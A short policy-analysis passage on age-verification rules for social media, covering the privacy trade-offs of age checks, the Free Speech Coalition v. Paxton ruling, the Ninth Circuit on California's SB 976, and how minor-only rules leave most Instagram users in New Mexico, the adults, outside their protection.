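Rules for children require companies to know who is a child. Checking identity documents or estimating ages from faces creates privacy risks for everyone, and mistakes can shut adults out or let children through. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That case concerned material that states may already keep from children, so it doesn't settle whether a state can require the same checks before someone reads ordinary posts. The Ninth Circuit found it too early to rule on SB 976's age checks, which were not due to begin until 2027.

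The American measures also leave the existing ranking in place for adults. According to Meta's data in the New Mexico case, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024 and just over a million adult users. A rule that protects only minors would not cover about 84 percent of these users. Free-speech law and the principle that adults may make unwise choices partly explain this limit, but adults can also find a feed hard to stop using. The European findings cover vulnerable adults as well, and the change to viewing time that the Commission wants from TikTok is not limited to children.
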